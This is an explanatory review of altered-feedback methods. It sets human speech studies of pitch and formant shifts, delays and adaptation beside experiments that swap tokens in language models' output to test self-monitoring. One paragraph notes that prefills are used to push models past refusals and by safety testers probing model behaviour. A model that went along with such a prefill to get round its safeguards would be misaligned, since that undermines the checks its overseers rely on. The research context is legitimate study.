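# Altering a Model's Own Output as It Writes: A Method for Studying Self-Monitoring

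## How speakers and language models receive their own output

Altered feedback is an experimental method for testing how closely speakers monitor what they say. As a person talks, the experimenter changes the speech before it reaches their ears and watches for a reaction. Speech scientists have used this method since at least the 1950s. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write a reply piece by piece and take in each piece as input before producing the next, so an experimenter can change a piece before the model takes it in.

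Ozker and Hagoort (2025), in *Susceptibility to auditory feedback manipulations and individual variability*, asked 40 Dutch speakers to hold the vowel "aaah" for about four seconds while they listened to themselves through headphones. At an unpredictable moment, a computer raised or lowered the pitch they heard by one or two semitones for 300 milliseconds. On average, the speakers' own pitch moved in the opposite direction, but only by roughly 6 to 10 hundredths of a semitone, and this response peaked about half a second after the shift began. In more than a third of individual trials, however, the voice followed the shift.

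Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, ran a comparable experiment on 19 language models. The models answered easy factual questions, and whenever a model wrote "the", Cetoli's program replaced it with an unrelated word before the model continued. When "canoe" replaced "the", Google's Gemma 4 31B answered a question about the capital of Australia with "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." The model reached the right answer, but nothing in its reply suggested that someone had altered its text. Across all the models, fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been swapped.

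### The loop in speech

Houde and Nagarajan (2011), in *Speech Production as State Feedback Control*, describe how a speaker's intended message becomes sound that the speaker hears. The message gives rise to neural signals, which activate the muscles of the lips, tongue and other articulators, and the vocal tract turns their movement into sound. Part of that sound returns to the speaker through the air and through the bones of the skull.

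According to Sreedhar and Daliri (2026) in *The complex impact of auditory error direction, magnitude, and exposure*, speakers develop internal models through years of practice. These are learned associations between motor commands and the sounds they cause. While planning a speech sound, the brain uses these models to predict what it will hear. It then compares the prediction with the actual sound and adjusts the movement if the two differ. Speech scientists call this a comparator account. Comparator theories differ on where the prediction comes from. In some, motor areas send the auditory areas a duplicate of each command, called an efference copy. Others don't include this copy. But the three models that Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026) compare in *Active inference and speech motor control* all include some kind of error signal, computed from the difference between predicted and actual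 sensation.

Hearing is too slow to control speech by itself. Houde and Nagarajan estimate that the brain needs about 30 to 100 milliseconds to extract features such as pitch from incoming sound, while a syllable lasts only about 100 to 200 milliseconds. A speaker who waited to hear each sound before preparing the next would always fall behind. This fits how adults use feedback, since they adjust their speech to what they hear but can speak without hearing themselves. People who go deaf as adults quickly lose fine control of pitch and loudness but stay intelligible for decades.

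Speakers also feel the position of the jaw and tongue, feel surfaces touch inside the mouth, and see how listeners react. An altered-feedback experiment usually changes only the airborne sound. In the typical set-up, a microphone picks up the voice, a computer alters it, and headphones play it back within 50 milliseconds, so that someone who says "head" hears something closer to "had". Sreedhar and Daliri reduced the delay to about 18 milliseconds and played the altered voice 5 decibels louder than the original. Even then, feedback from the speaker's muscles and joints still matches the intended movement. This conflict with the altered sound is one reason to expect speakers to correct for only part of the alteration.

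### The loop in a language model

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate step, called sampling, then picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

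Suppose the text so far is x₁, x₂. The network computes the distribution P(x₃ | x₁, x₂), the sampler draws x₃ from it, and the network then computes P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃). To alter the feedback, an experimenter replaces x₃ with another token y. The next prediction becomes P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, y), and the model also conditions its later predictions on y.

A language model's feedback loop is much cleaner than a speaker's. Each token returns to the model complete and without noise, and the model cannot produce the next one until it arrives. The model has no jaw or tongue to provide a second source of feedback. However, later steps can draw on the internal activations left by earlier ones. What a model could detect, even in principle, depends a good deal on how much of the original prediction survives in those activations.

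Sampling also makes it harder to say what a model "intended". A speaker who means to say "green" normally says it, but a language model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and with random sampling a process outside the network picks one. Even unaltered text will then contain some words to which the network gave a low probability. Cetoli used greedy decoding, so chance played no part in those replies. The closest thing to an intention is the probability distribution, or perhaps an internal representation of what comes later in the answer.

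Training makes language models differ further from human speakers. Children hear themselves as they learn to talk, and Houde and Nagarajan describe this feedback as critically important at that age. A language model starts without such feedback, as G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction*. During pretraining it learns to predict text from elsewhere, and the next token it reads comes from that text, whatever the model predicted. It reads its own output only later, in ordinary use and in some forms of post-training, the stage in which developers turn the predictor into an assistant. Because the model has constantly read tokens that differ from its best guess, such a token is not in itself evidence that someone has interfered.

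Experimenters can alter a model's output at several points before the model reads it back. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Those tokens return as input like any others, and a researcher can edit them. Another common technique is the prefill, text that someone else places in the model's turn and that the model continues as if it had written it. Lindsey notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that people also use prefills to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Safety testers use them to see how a model continues from a beginning it might never have written. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted three kinds of text: a chain of thought that broke off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, and an entire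 earlier turn of the conversation.

Swapping a token while a model is writing leaves the model in the same state as a prefill made of its own text up to that point plus the substituted token. This is because the experimenter discards the sampled token before it enters the network.

Researchers describe the origin of text in a model's context as "on-policy" or "off-policy", terms from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a system's rule for choosing what to do next. A language model's policy maps the text so far to the next token. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls learning on-policy when the current model generated the training text and off-policy when the text came from outside. The terms also apply to text that a model only reads, where on-policy text is what the model itself sampled in this context and all other text is off-policy. An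 answer that the same model wrote last week, pasted into a new conversation, is off-policy in this strict sense even though the model wrote every word. A reply with one swapped token is a mixture, since the model sampled the later words itself but might have written something quite different without the swap.

### What counts as self-monitoring

Lind and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speech Production*, define verbal self-monitoring as the processes by which speakers inspect their own speech and intervene when something goes wrong. They add that theories differ over the standard speakers check their speech against, which might be a predicted syllable, a selected word or the whole message. In one prominent theory, speakers use no such standard, and competition inside the production system is the sign that an error is likely.

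A narrower definition of self-monitoring, as checking one's own output against what one intended or predicted, is more useful for comparing people with language models. This check requires information that an outside reader lacks, whereas noticing errors in general does not. The psychologist Willem Levelt's influential theory of monitoring, which Nozari (2020) quotes in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, shows how easily the two can be conflated. On Levelt's account, speakers listen to themselves much as they listen to others, and they check what they hear both for linguistic correctness and for agreement between the intended and the delivered message. Anyone who knows the language can check for correctness, but only the speaker can check whether the message matches what was intended. *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models* likewise treats monitoring one's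 own speech and monitoring a partner's as separate tasks, although it proposes that both use prediction.

Recognising one's own style is a separate ability. A novelist can recognise a paragraph she wrote thirty years ago without remembering what she meant to write. Language models may have a similar ability, which could be mistaken for self-monitoring. Wang and colleagues warn of one version of this problem, in which a model might reject inserted text simply because the content is out of character for it.

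Suppose a model is about to write "large" and an experimenter substitutes "big". The sentence is still grammatical and true, and it still sounds like the model, so neither knowledge of English nor familiarity with the model's habits will expose the change. A system could detect it only if it had kept some trace of its prediction for that position. Even then it might fail, because if the model had also given "big" a fair probability, the sampler could have picked it without the experimenter.

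Replacing "the" with "canoe" is at the other extreme, since any reader would stumble over it. The Canoeberra reply is a repair, but a model could make the same repair to a stranger's sentence. The pitch experiment provides somewhat better evidence of self-monitoring. On average, speakers changed their pitch in the direction opposite to the shift, as one would expect if they were trying to keep the pitch they had been aiming for.

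Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, apply a definition close to the narrow one to small artificial agents that learn to signal to each other. Their agents count as self-monitoring if they detect a mismatch between the intended message and the echo they receive. A system that can produce language may not be able to keep track of what it has actually said, and *What Did I Just Say?* (2026), a study of models that talk in real time, treats the two as distinct capabilities.

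### Why researchers intervene

For a long time the main evidence about speech planning came from natural slips. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) cite the example of a speaker who says "cuff of coffee" in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*. The slip suggests that the speaker had planned "coffee" before finishing "cup". But slips have a serious weakness as evidence about monitoring, because the researcher has to guess the intention from the error. The speaker also both said and heard "cuff", so any correction could have come from hearing the word or from some internal signal that the movement had gone wrong.

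Altering the feedback makes what a speaker hears differ from what the speaker said. The experimenter has a record of both and knows exactly when they began to differ. If a speaker says "head" correctly, hears something else, and then changes their voice, the cause lies in what they heard.

The experimenter also chooses the size of the error and when it occurs. Sreedhar and Daliri measured the acoustic distance between two neighbouring vowels for each participant and set their alterations at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times that distance. They altered 18 of the 120 trials in a block, choosing random positions so that participants could not prepare for the change. At least two unaltered trials came before each altered one and served as a baseline. The unaltered trial after it showed whether any effect had carried over.

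Researchers can run a language model on the same text twice, once with the original token and once with a replacement, and compare the predictions that follow. No speech laboratory can return a speaker to the same point in a sentence and change one word. Researchers can also see the model's full set of probabilities at every step, including the probability of the token they replaced. Natural mistakes are much less useful because they come from the model's own distribution. The model may have assigned a wrong answer a high probability, in which case not flagging the mistake would not be a failure of self-monitoring.

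One drawback of intervention is that an altered signal can be strange as well as wrong. Wu and Xiao address a related problem with a yoked control. In their main condition, an agent hears an echo of its own message. In the control, it hears a message it sent in a different episode. The control echo has the same overall statistics but is unrelated to what the agent has just sent. An agent that reacts only to the general character of the signal should behave the same way in both conditions, whereas one that compares the echo with the message it just sent should not.

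### Registration, correction and report

"Noticing" an alteration can refer to several outcomes in a speaker or a model, and an experiment may find one without the others.

Registration is a measurable internal or predictive change after an alteration, whether or not behaviour changes. In people, researchers might look for it in recordings of brain activity. In language models, the usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token based on the preceding text. Using natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.9. Cetoli found that, in all 19 models, the words following a swap had higher surprisal than words in unaltered answers.

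A correction is later output that undoes or opposes the alteration, with or without a remark. Examples include the small pitch movements in Ozker and Hagoort's experiment and the return from "Canoeberra" to "Canberra". Researchers define the term differently, however. Cetoli labels any reply that still gives the right answer "corrected", even if it continued past the odd word without repairing anything.

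A report is a statement that the output was altered. A speaker or model may volunteer it or give it in answer to a question, and these are different tests. Without a question, a speaker or model may notice the change but see no reason to mention it. A "yes" to a direct question may be a guess, so it means little unless the researcher knows how often the same speaker or model answers "yes" when nothing was altered. A correction such as "Wait, I mean Canberra" is not a report, because it presents the odd word as the model's own mistake.

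Wang and colleagues make a similar separation in their measurements. They score whether a model identifies inserted text when asked (detection) and, separately, whether its continuation drifts back towards the answer it would normally give (resistance). A model can drift back while still claiming the inserted words as its own, or disown the words and keep following them. Cetoli's swaps had a detectable effect on every model's predictions, but almost no model explicitly reported them, so a researcher who collected only the reports would have concluded that the models missed the swaps.

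## How speakers correct their voices when what they hear is altered

### The apparatus

Jones and Munhall (2002) describe a typical altered-feedback apparatus in *The role of auditory feedback during phonation*. Participants sat in a soundproof booth and wore a headset microphone about 7 centimetres from the mouth. The signal went through an amplifier and a filter to a commercial pitch shifter, which added a delay of only 3 to 4 milliseconds. Earphones with foam tips played the shifted voice into the ear canals.

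The hardest part is keeping speakers from hearing their real voice. Jones and Munhall covered it with noise and a babble of many speakers at about 75 decibels. Sreedhar and Daliri instead made the altered voice louder than the original. Ning (2025) did the same in *The impact of musical expertise and directional isotropy*, but by 10 decibels and with a delay of 14 to 20 milliseconds. Neither method is likely to remove the natural voice completely, so speakers probably hear a mix of both, but mostly the altered voice.

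The pitch of a voice depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Researchers measure changes in pitch in cents, with 100 cents to a semitone and 1,200 to an octave:

cents = 1200 × log₂(f / f₀)

Here f is the frequency at a given moment and f₀ is the speaker's average frequency just before the shift. If someone holds a note at 200 hertz and hears it at 212, the shift is about 100 cents. For a voice at 100 hertz, the same interval is 6 hertz. Measuring in cents lets researchers compare high and low voices directly.

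Formants are resonances of the vocal tract, and their frequencies distinguish one vowel from another. The first formant, or F1, depends mainly on tongue height. As Ballard, Halaki and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Investigation of Compensation and Adaptation to Auditory Perturbations*, raising F1 in the vowel of "head" makes it sound as if the tongue had dropped. Speakers can counter the shift by lifting the tongue, which lowers F1 and moves the spoken vowel towards "hid".

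Most experiments in this section used sudden shifts, which come at moments or on trials that speakers can't predict, so any change in the voice is a reaction to the altered sound. A few used sustained shifts, which last for many utterances, and speakers also learn from these.

### How fast and how far the voice moves

Houde and Nagarajan cite a 1981 experiment by Elman as early evidence that speakers who hear their pitch shifted adjust their voices in the opposite direction. Burnett and colleagues timed this response in 1998. In *Don't Cut Off Your Tail* (2023), Miller, Kearney and colleagues pooled data from 22 experiments. They write that the first part of the response is involuntary and begins 100 to 150 milliseconds after the shift. A second part, which speakers can control, starts at around 300 milliseconds.

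Jones and Munhall tested 12 native speakers of Mandarin, a language in which pitch distinguishes words. The speakers said "ma" with a high, level tone, which gives the word the meaning "mother", and held it for about two seconds. On 40 of 100 utterances, the pitch in their earphones suddenly rose by a semitone. Jones and Munhall counted a response once the voice had moved more than two standard deviations from its average over the previous 250 milliseconds. All ten speakers in the final analysis lowered their pitch on average, with a mean delay of 211 milliseconds.

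A few very late responses pulled up the Mandarin average. The speakers' median delays averaged 141 milliseconds, which is closer to the 114 and 130 milliseconds that a review, *Using altered auditory feedback to study pitch compensation and adaptation* (2024), gives for speakers of non-tonal languages holding a vowel. The two groups may therefore not differ much.

The size of the response varies much more. The same review gives 30 to 40 cents for English speakers holding a vowel, 49 to 84 cents for Mandarin speakers saying two-syllable phrases, and 20 to 30 cents for Mandarin speakers saying a whole sentence. The Dutch speakers in Ozker and Hagoort's experiment changed their pitch by less than 11 cents. In another review, *Pediatric Responses to Fundamental and Formant Frequency Altered Auditory Feedback* (2022), the average response stays below 60 cents even though the experimenters used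 shifts as large as 600 cents.

Speakers oppose formant shifts in the same way. Houde and Nagarajan cite 2006 experiments by Purcell and Munhall, and Tourville and colleagues studied sudden shifts in 2008. When Tourville's group raised F1 so that "head" sounded more like "had", speakers moved their vowel closer to the one in "hid". The change appeared within 165 milliseconds of the start of voicing, while the speaker was still saying the vowel. Speakers correct for less than 30 per cent of a formant shift on average, according to the 2022 review.

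Miller and colleagues report much smaller corrections. Among speakers without a neurological disorder, the median correction was 6.7 per cent of the shift for pitch (just over 300 speakers) and 1.6 per cent for formants (about 200 speakers). These figures cover only the period from 100 to 250 milliseconds after the shift, which they chose to exclude the voluntary part of the response. Many speakers had barely started to react by then, and corrections for formants keep growing afterwards, so the peak corrections could be much larger.

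### Voices that follow the shift

Ning asked 36 Mandarin speakers to hold a steady vowel or glide up or down in pitch, and told them to ignore any change in what they heard. The pitch they heard shifted by 100 cents for a fifth of a second. Their own pitch moved against the shift in 50 per cent of trials and with it in 42 per cent. Only 2 per cent of trials showed no response, and the rest had faulty pitch measurements.

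Ning concludes that responses in both directions are automatic. The data may not fully support this, because a voice always drifts a little. Ning's recordings ran for a full second from the start of the shift, and in that time ordinary drift could have crossed the threshold for counting as a response.

One popular explanation for following is that speakers sometimes mistake the altered voice for someone else's and match it, as a singer tunes to a choir. Following would then be a different kind of response from correction, and many researchers have treated it that way. Miller and colleagues found that 59 of 147 published studies of sudden shifts had removed some data because of the type of response. Some pitch studies discarded as much as 44 per cent of their data.

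If some speakers opposed the shifts and others followed them, a graph of speakers' average responses should have two peaks. Miller and colleagues found no significant sign of a second peak for either pitch or formants. About 13 per cent of speakers followed pitch shifts on average, and 28 per cent followed formant shifts, but they formed the tail of a single distribution centred on a small correction. Following is more common with formants partly because the typical correction is so close to zero. The middle half of speakers spanned about 4 percentage points around a median of only 1.6, so even modest variation makes many of them follow the shift.

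Removing the followers therefore inflates the average correction. Suppose five speakers correct by 30, 20, 10, 0 and −10 per cent, where the negative number means the speaker followed the alteration. Their average correction is 10 per cent, but dropping the last two speakers doubles it to 20 per cent.

The pooled analysis used each speaker's average, so it doesn't rule out two kinds of response on individual trials. It also had enough data to detect only a fairly clear separation between groups. For individual trials, Miller and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Franken and colleagues, who found that the direction of the response depends partly on what the voice was doing just before the shift. If a voice is already drifting upwards when an upward shift arrives, a small downward correction may not be enough to reverse the drift, so the speaker can appear to follow the shift while correcting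 for it.

### The comparator equation

A simple equation shows why the comparator account predicts only a partial correction. Let s be the shift, d the change in the speaker's own voice and g the gain, which is the strength of the reaction to a given error. With s and d in cents, the speaker hears an error of s + d and opposes it in proportion:

d = −g(s + d)

Collecting the terms in d gives d(1 + g) = −gs, and therefore

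d = −gs / (1 + g)

Suppose an experimenter raises the pitch a speaker hears by 100 cents and the speaker lowers their own pitch by 30. The speaker still hears a voice that is 70 cents too high, so the gain is 30/70, or about 0.43. Cancelling 90 per cent of the shift would take a gain of 9, and no finite gain would cancel all of it, because the correction depends on the remaining error.

A gain that high could make a system with slow feedback unstable. For example, if a speaker adjusted in steps and based each new value of d on the error from one step earlier, a gain of 0.43 and a shift of 100 cents would take d from −43 to −25, −32 and −29 before it settled at −30. With a gain of 1.5, d would go from −150 to +75 to −262, and the swings would keep growing. Houde and Nagarajan cite this kind of instability as a reason the first response to any shift has to be small.

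But delay can't be the whole explanation. By building up small corrections step by step, a speaker could eventually cancel a constant shift without large swings. Yet Houde and Nagarajan note that speakers often correct for no more than 10 or 20 per cent of an alteration, and that correction usually remains incomplete even when the shift lasts long enough for slow adjustment.

### Felt position and other missing terms

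The equation includes what the speaker hears but leaves out what the speaker feels. When someone lifts the tongue to cancel a formant shift, the vowel sounds right but the tongue feels out of place. Houde and Nagarajan point out that no correction can remove both the error the speaker hears and the error the speaker feels.

Felt position can be added as a second gain, h, which pulls the voice back towards its normal setting:

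d = −g(s + d) − hd, which gives d = −gs / (1 + g + h)

A 100-cent shift again produces a 30-cent correction if g is 1 and h is about 1.33, so the measurement alone can't show whether a speaker reacts weakly to the sound, or reacts strongly but is held back by the feel of the movement. Bradshaw and colleagues discuss a simplified model by Kearney and colleagues, which simulated responses to unexpected pitch shifts using only the two gains and a delay.

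In *Integration of auditory and somatosensory error signals*, Feng, Gracco and Max (2011) studied adaptation, the learned change that builds up when a shift is repeated. They raised F1 in the speakers' headphones and, in some conditions, used a robotic device to make the jaw open more or less than usual. All eight speakers lowered their F1 whether or not the device moved the jaw. Disturbing the felt position of the jaw evidently does not stop speakers from learning to correct what they hear.

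Speakers correct a larger fraction of small shifts than of large ones, but the equation, even with the extra term, predicts the same fraction for every shift. Houde and two colleagues kept F1 shifted long enough for speakers to adapt, and the speakers corrected about half of a 250-hertz shift but nearly all of a 50-hertz one. Burnett and colleagues found that speakers fully corrected pitch shifts of 25 cents. In Ozker and Hagoort's data, the average response was about 8 cents whether the shift was 100 or 200 cents. One possible reason is that speakers tolerate a fixed amount of felt mismatch and increasingly resist corrections that exceed it. In the equation, h would then have to rise with the size of the correction.

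The gain also changes with the task. According to the 2024 review, Mandarin speakers asking a question responded by 26 cents when the shift came 160 milliseconds into the utterance, but by only 16 cents when it came at 340 milliseconds. Ning summarises a study in which German speakers corrected more when they sang a nonsense word on a set note than when they spoke it. A value of g measured for a speaker in one task may therefore not apply to the same speaker in another.

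### Shifts that cross a vowel boundary

The discussion so far has assumed that an error of a given size has the same effect wherever it falls. Niziolek and Guenther (2013) tested this assumption in *Vowel Category Boundaries Enhance Cortical and Behavioral Responses to Speech Feedback Alterations*. Speakers said words such as "bed" and "dead", and on some trials they heard their own voices with the formants shifted. For the eight speakers whose data Miller and colleagues reused, the first formant moved by an average of 18 per cent and the second by 7 per cent, on a quarter of 400 trials.

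Speakers corrected more when a shift moved the sound into a neighbouring vowel than when an equally large shift left it within the same vowel. In her doctoral thesis at MIT, Niziolek reports that shifts into a neighbouring vowel also produced more activity in superior temporal and inferior frontal brain regions, which are involved in hearing and in planning speech. People who corrected more tended to show more activity there.

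Evidence from tones is less consistent. In an earlier experiment, Ning tested 26 speakers of Taiwanese Southern Min, a language with high, middle and low level tones. Speakers' responses were larger and faster when the pitch shift turned a high or low tone into a middle one. Shifting a middle tone to high or low had no such effect, and a later experiment with rising and falling tones did not find the effect either.

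The boundary effect makes it harder to treat all correction as self-monitoring. Any listener could tell that "bed" had turned into "bad", so part of the extra response may come from hearing the wrong word. Shifts within a vowel are better evidence of self-monitoring, because the speaker's voice moves against the change even though a stranger would still hear an acceptable "bed". The speaker must be using a finer standard than the vowel categories shared by everyone who knows the language.

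### Three models of the comparison

The boundary experiment also helps distinguish three models of speech control, which differ in what the speaker compares the sound with. The best known is Guenther's DIVA ("directions into velocities of articulators"), which combines commands prepared in advance with corrections based on hearing and on felt position. Fluent speech relies mostly on the prepared commands, according to *A neurocomputational view of the effects of Parkinson’s disease on speech production* (2024).

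DIVA's target for a speech sound is a region, and any sound inside it counts as correct. This explains why speakers respond more strongly when a shift crosses into another vowel. However, Bradshaw and colleagues note that DIVA predicts no correction for shifts that stay inside the region, and speakers do correct for those.

Houde and Nagarajan's model, state feedback control, starts from an estimate of what the vocal tract is doing, including the positions and speeds of its parts. The brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the next state and the sound it should make. It holds that prediction until the delayed sound arrives, and then updates the estimate:

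new estimate = predicted state + K × (heard sound − predicted sound)

The Kalman gain, K, sets how much an error in the sound changes the estimate. Its best value is small when auditory feedback is noisy or delayed. If an experimenter raises the pitch that the speaker hears, the estimate shifts towards the vocal folds vibrating too fast. The next command then slows them down, although they were vibrating at the right speed.

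The prediction comes from the command the speaker has just issued, so any departure from that prediction is an error. The model can therefore explain corrections within a vowel, but not why the response would be stronger at the boundary.

State feedback control also makes two separate comparisons. It compares the sound with the expected result of the command, and it compares the estimated state with the state the speaker wants. If a speaker means to say "head" but issues the command for "had", the sound matches the expected result, so only the second comparison can reveal the mistake.

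Brain recordings support the idea that speakers use their own motor commands to predict how they will sound. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's voice while they are speaking than to a recording of similar speech. Houde and Nagarajan report that this difference disappears when experimenters alter the feedback. They also found that a general dampening of the auditory cortex during speech explains very little of the difference. The match between the expected and actual sound seems to matter, which is hard to explain if speakers listen to themselves as they would to anyone else.

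The third model, active inference, replaces motor commands with predictions. In the version Bradshaw and colleagues propose for speech, the brain predicts how the muscles should feel, and reflexes move them until the prediction comes true. After a shift, the brain revises its expectation of which sound goes with the current position of the vocal tract. It then works out a new position that should produce the intended sound. How much it revises this expectation depends on "precision", the weight the brain gives to hearing relative to its own prediction. Random shifts make hearing seem unreliable, so the correction is small.

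Active inference treats the expected sound as a probability distribution. A shift within a vowel produces some error, and a shift across the boundary between vowels produces more, which fits both parts of Niziolek and Guenther's result. Active inference can also account for speakers who follow the shift instead of opposing it. If the heard voice gets enough weight, the speaker's target moves towards it, and so does the speaker's voice. Opposing and following responses would then lie on a continuum, consistent with the single distribution that Miller and colleagues found.

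This flexibility is also a reason for caution, because without an independent measure of precision, a researcher could choose a value after the fact to fit almost any response. Bradshaw and colleagues list computer simulations of compensation as future work, whereas researchers have already simulated it for pitch with the simplified version of DIVA. But one distinctive prediction of Bradshaw and colleagues' account is that even a single random shift should slightly change how the speaker produces the next utterance. They cite an analysis of more than 90 speakers by Hantzsch and colleagues that found this effect.

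## Learning from altered feedback, and the effect of delay

When speakers hear the same shift in their own speech on every utterance, they soon begin each word already adjusted for it. This adaptation can persist after the shift is removed.

### The four phases of an adaptation experiment

Kearney, Nieto-Castañón and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple 3-Parameter Model for Examining Adaptation in Speech and Voice Production*, describe the usual design. In the baseline phase, speakers hear their voices unaltered. The shift in feedback then grows from zero to its full size during the ramp phase and stays there during the hold phase. Afterward, feedback returns abruptly to normal. Each phase typically has 10 to 100 trials, with most trials in the hold phase.

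Suppose the shift raises F1, and the speaker responds by lowering it. During the hold phase, the speaker could be correcting each vowel while hearing it, planning a vowel with a lower F1 from the start, or both. The return to normal feedback separates the two processes. A speaker who had only been reacting would go straight back to the baseline vowel, because there is no longer an error to correct. A speaker who has learned shows an aftereffect, still saying the vowel with F1 too low and drifting back over the next several words. The headphones are now accurate, so the aftereffect must come from what the speaker expects. After many altered words, the speaker predicts that the usual movement for "head" will sound wrong and plans a different one.

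Researchers can also look for learning while the shift is still on. They can cover the voice with noise on some trials, so the speaker has no feedback to react to. Or they can measure only the first 100 milliseconds of the vowel, before any correction based on hearing can begin.

### Two experiments with vowels

Houde and Jordan (2002), in *Sensorimotor Adaptation of Speech I*, give the full account of an experiment they first published in 1998. They modelled it on studies of people who reach for objects while wearing prism glasses, which shift everything they see. The wearers miss at first and then learn to reach accurately. When they take the glasses off, they miss in the opposite direction.

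Eight male students at MIT whispered words such as "pep" for two hours, which reduced the sound that reached their ears through the skull. A computer played each whisper back after 16 milliseconds with its formants shifted along a path of five vowels, those in "peep", "pip", "pep", "pap" and "pop". Four of the men heard their vowel move two steps towards "peep", and the other four heard it move two steps towards "pop". The shift grew over 20 minutes and stayed at full strength for another 77. By the end, the men had moved their own vowel about one step in the opposite direction on average, cancelling half the shift, though individuals ranged from cancelling almost none of it to nearly all.

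Noise covered the men's voices on half of all words, and the experiment never returned to normal feedback. Their vowels stayed displaced under the noise, although by less than when they could hear themselves. The difference was probably correction they made while listening. The learning also carried over to words the men never heard in altered form, so they had evidently learned more than a new way to say four particular words. In an earlier conference paper, *Adaptation in Speech Motor Control*, Houde and Jordan report significant carry-over to new consonants ("peg") and new vowels ("pip" and "pap").

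About a month later, the same men returned for a control session with no shift in the feedback. Their vowels were still displaced at the start by about 0.4 of a step in the direction they had learned. Houde and Jordan suggest that the learning may have been tied to the laboratory, or to whispering, which people do too rarely for the learning to wear off.

In *Does Schwa Have an Auditory Target?* (2019), Bakst and Niziolek had seventeen students read five two-syllable words, such as "beta" and "adept", in ordinary voiced speech. A computer raised the F1 they heard by 100 mels, a unit based on perceived pitch. This is about 120 hertz at frequencies near 600 hertz. The students lowered their own F1 by 39 hertz on average, about a third of the shift. While the shift was held at its full size, they lowered F1 by 8 hertz more in the second syllable than in the first. When loud noise then covered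 their voices, they still lowered F1, but the difference between syllables disappeared. Bakst and Niziolek conclude that the extra 8 hertz came from hearing the first syllable and correcting the second, while the rest was learned.

### How a correction becomes a habit

Kearney and colleagues describe the learning with a simplified version of DIVA. Let m be the prepared command for a word, measured as its distance from the speaker's baseline F1, and let s be the shift. As before, the correction c made during word n depends on both the heard and the felt error, here with gains a and b:

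c(n) = −a(m(n) + s) − b·m(n)

The next command then absorbs a fraction r of that correction:

m(n+1) = m(n) + r·c(n)

With a shift of 100 hertz, a and b both 0.2, and r at 0.25, the correction on the first altered word is −20 hertz because the command is still at baseline. The second word therefore starts 5 hertz below baseline, and the third starts 9.5 hertz below. The command eventually settles at −as/(a + b), or −50 hertz, where the corrections from the sound and from the feel of the movement cancel. When s returns to zero, the command starts at −50 hertz and moves a tenth of the remaining distance back to baseline with each word. Ten words later, it is still about 17 hertz low.

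This model fits published data closely, with an average correlation of 0.95 across six data sets. But most adaptation curves are smooth, so other models with three adjustable parameters might fit them about as well. The model's assumption that speakers learn by storing their corrections is more doubtful. They might instead learn directly from the mismatch between the sound they predicted and the sound they heard, whether or not they correct anything.

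*Audiomotor prediction errors drive speech adaptation without overt movement* (2025) tested this by separating planning from speaking. Speakers prepared a word, and on some trials they were suddenly signaled not to say it. Without movement there was no correction to store, yet altered sound still changed how they said the next word. The change was about one-third smaller than after words spoken aloud, according to the 2026 journal version, *Audiomotor prediction errors drive speech adaptation*. A wrong prediction therefore seems to be enough for learning, although stored corrections may account for some of the difference.

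Brain imaging provides less direct evidence that is consistent with this. In *The corticocerebellar network in speech adaptation*, Yuan (2026) scanned 48 Mandarin speakers as they adapted to a raised F1. Activity fell in the sensorimotor cortex and rose in the left posterior cerebellum. Yuan interprets the increase as the brain revising its predictions.

### The cost of correcting

Adaptation usually levels off as the shift grows. Ronayette, Cignetti and colleagues (2026), in *Articulatory effort modulates speech adaptation to auditory perturbations*, asked whether physical effort is part of the reason. French speakers said "nœud" (knot) while a computer raised their second formant in 5 per cent steps up to 50 per cent, which made the word sound more like "nez" (nose). They could counter this by rounding their lips more. Each speaker did the task twice, once with a flexible tube between the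 lips and once with a stiffer one. It took 0.40 newtons to squeeze the flexible tube by 6 millimetres and 2.25 newtons to squeeze the stiffer one by the same amount.

Speakers corrected equally with both tubes up to a shift of about 25 per cent. Beyond that, they corrected less with the stiffer tube, even though their lip muscles were working harder. Eleven speakers' corrections levelled off with both tubes, starting at a shift about 9 percentage points smaller with the stiffer one. At large shifts, some speakers seem to have pulled the tongue back instead.

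These results come from 21 of the 36 people tested, mainly because Ronayette and colleagues kept only speakers who used their lips to correct in both sessions. They also measured the formants near the end of the word and never returned the feedback to normal. Their figures therefore combine learning with correction during the word, and effort could have limited either. Even so, a weak response to a large shift doesn't show that the speaker failed to register it.

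### Delayed feedback

An experimenter can also play a speaker's voice back late without changing its sound. Houde and Jordan recount Lee's 1950 finding that this severely disrupts most people's speech. Speakers slow down and lengthen their vowels, and sometimes repeat sounds in a way that resembles stuttering. They can also produce sounds in the wrong order, which is the subject of *Delayed auditory feedback elicits serial order errors*. That paper cites early studies in which speech slowed most at delays of about 180 to 200 milliseconds.

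A delay of 200 milliseconds is about the length of a syllable, so speakers hear one syllable while producing the next, which may be why this delay is so disruptive. *Auditory imagery ability influences accuracy when singing with altered auditory feedback*, a study of singers, describes the effects of a longer, 600-millisecond delay as different in kind rather than simply worse, with possible disruption to longer phrases.

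Houde and Jordan point out that speakers cannot cancel a delay. A speaker who hears F1 too high can lower it, but cannot speak early enough for delayed sound to arrive on time. Slowing down may help a little, since the speaker is still producing a long vowel when its delayed copy arrives.

Delay also interferes with learning from other alterations. Max and Maffett (2015), in *Feedback delays eliminate auditory-motor learning in speech production*, combined shifted formants with delayed playback and found no adaptation at delays of 100 milliseconds or more. Mitsuya, Munhall and Purcell (2017) also tested a 100-millisecond delay but shifted only F1, and their speakers still adapted slightly. In their second experiment, adaptation shrank steadily as the delay grew.

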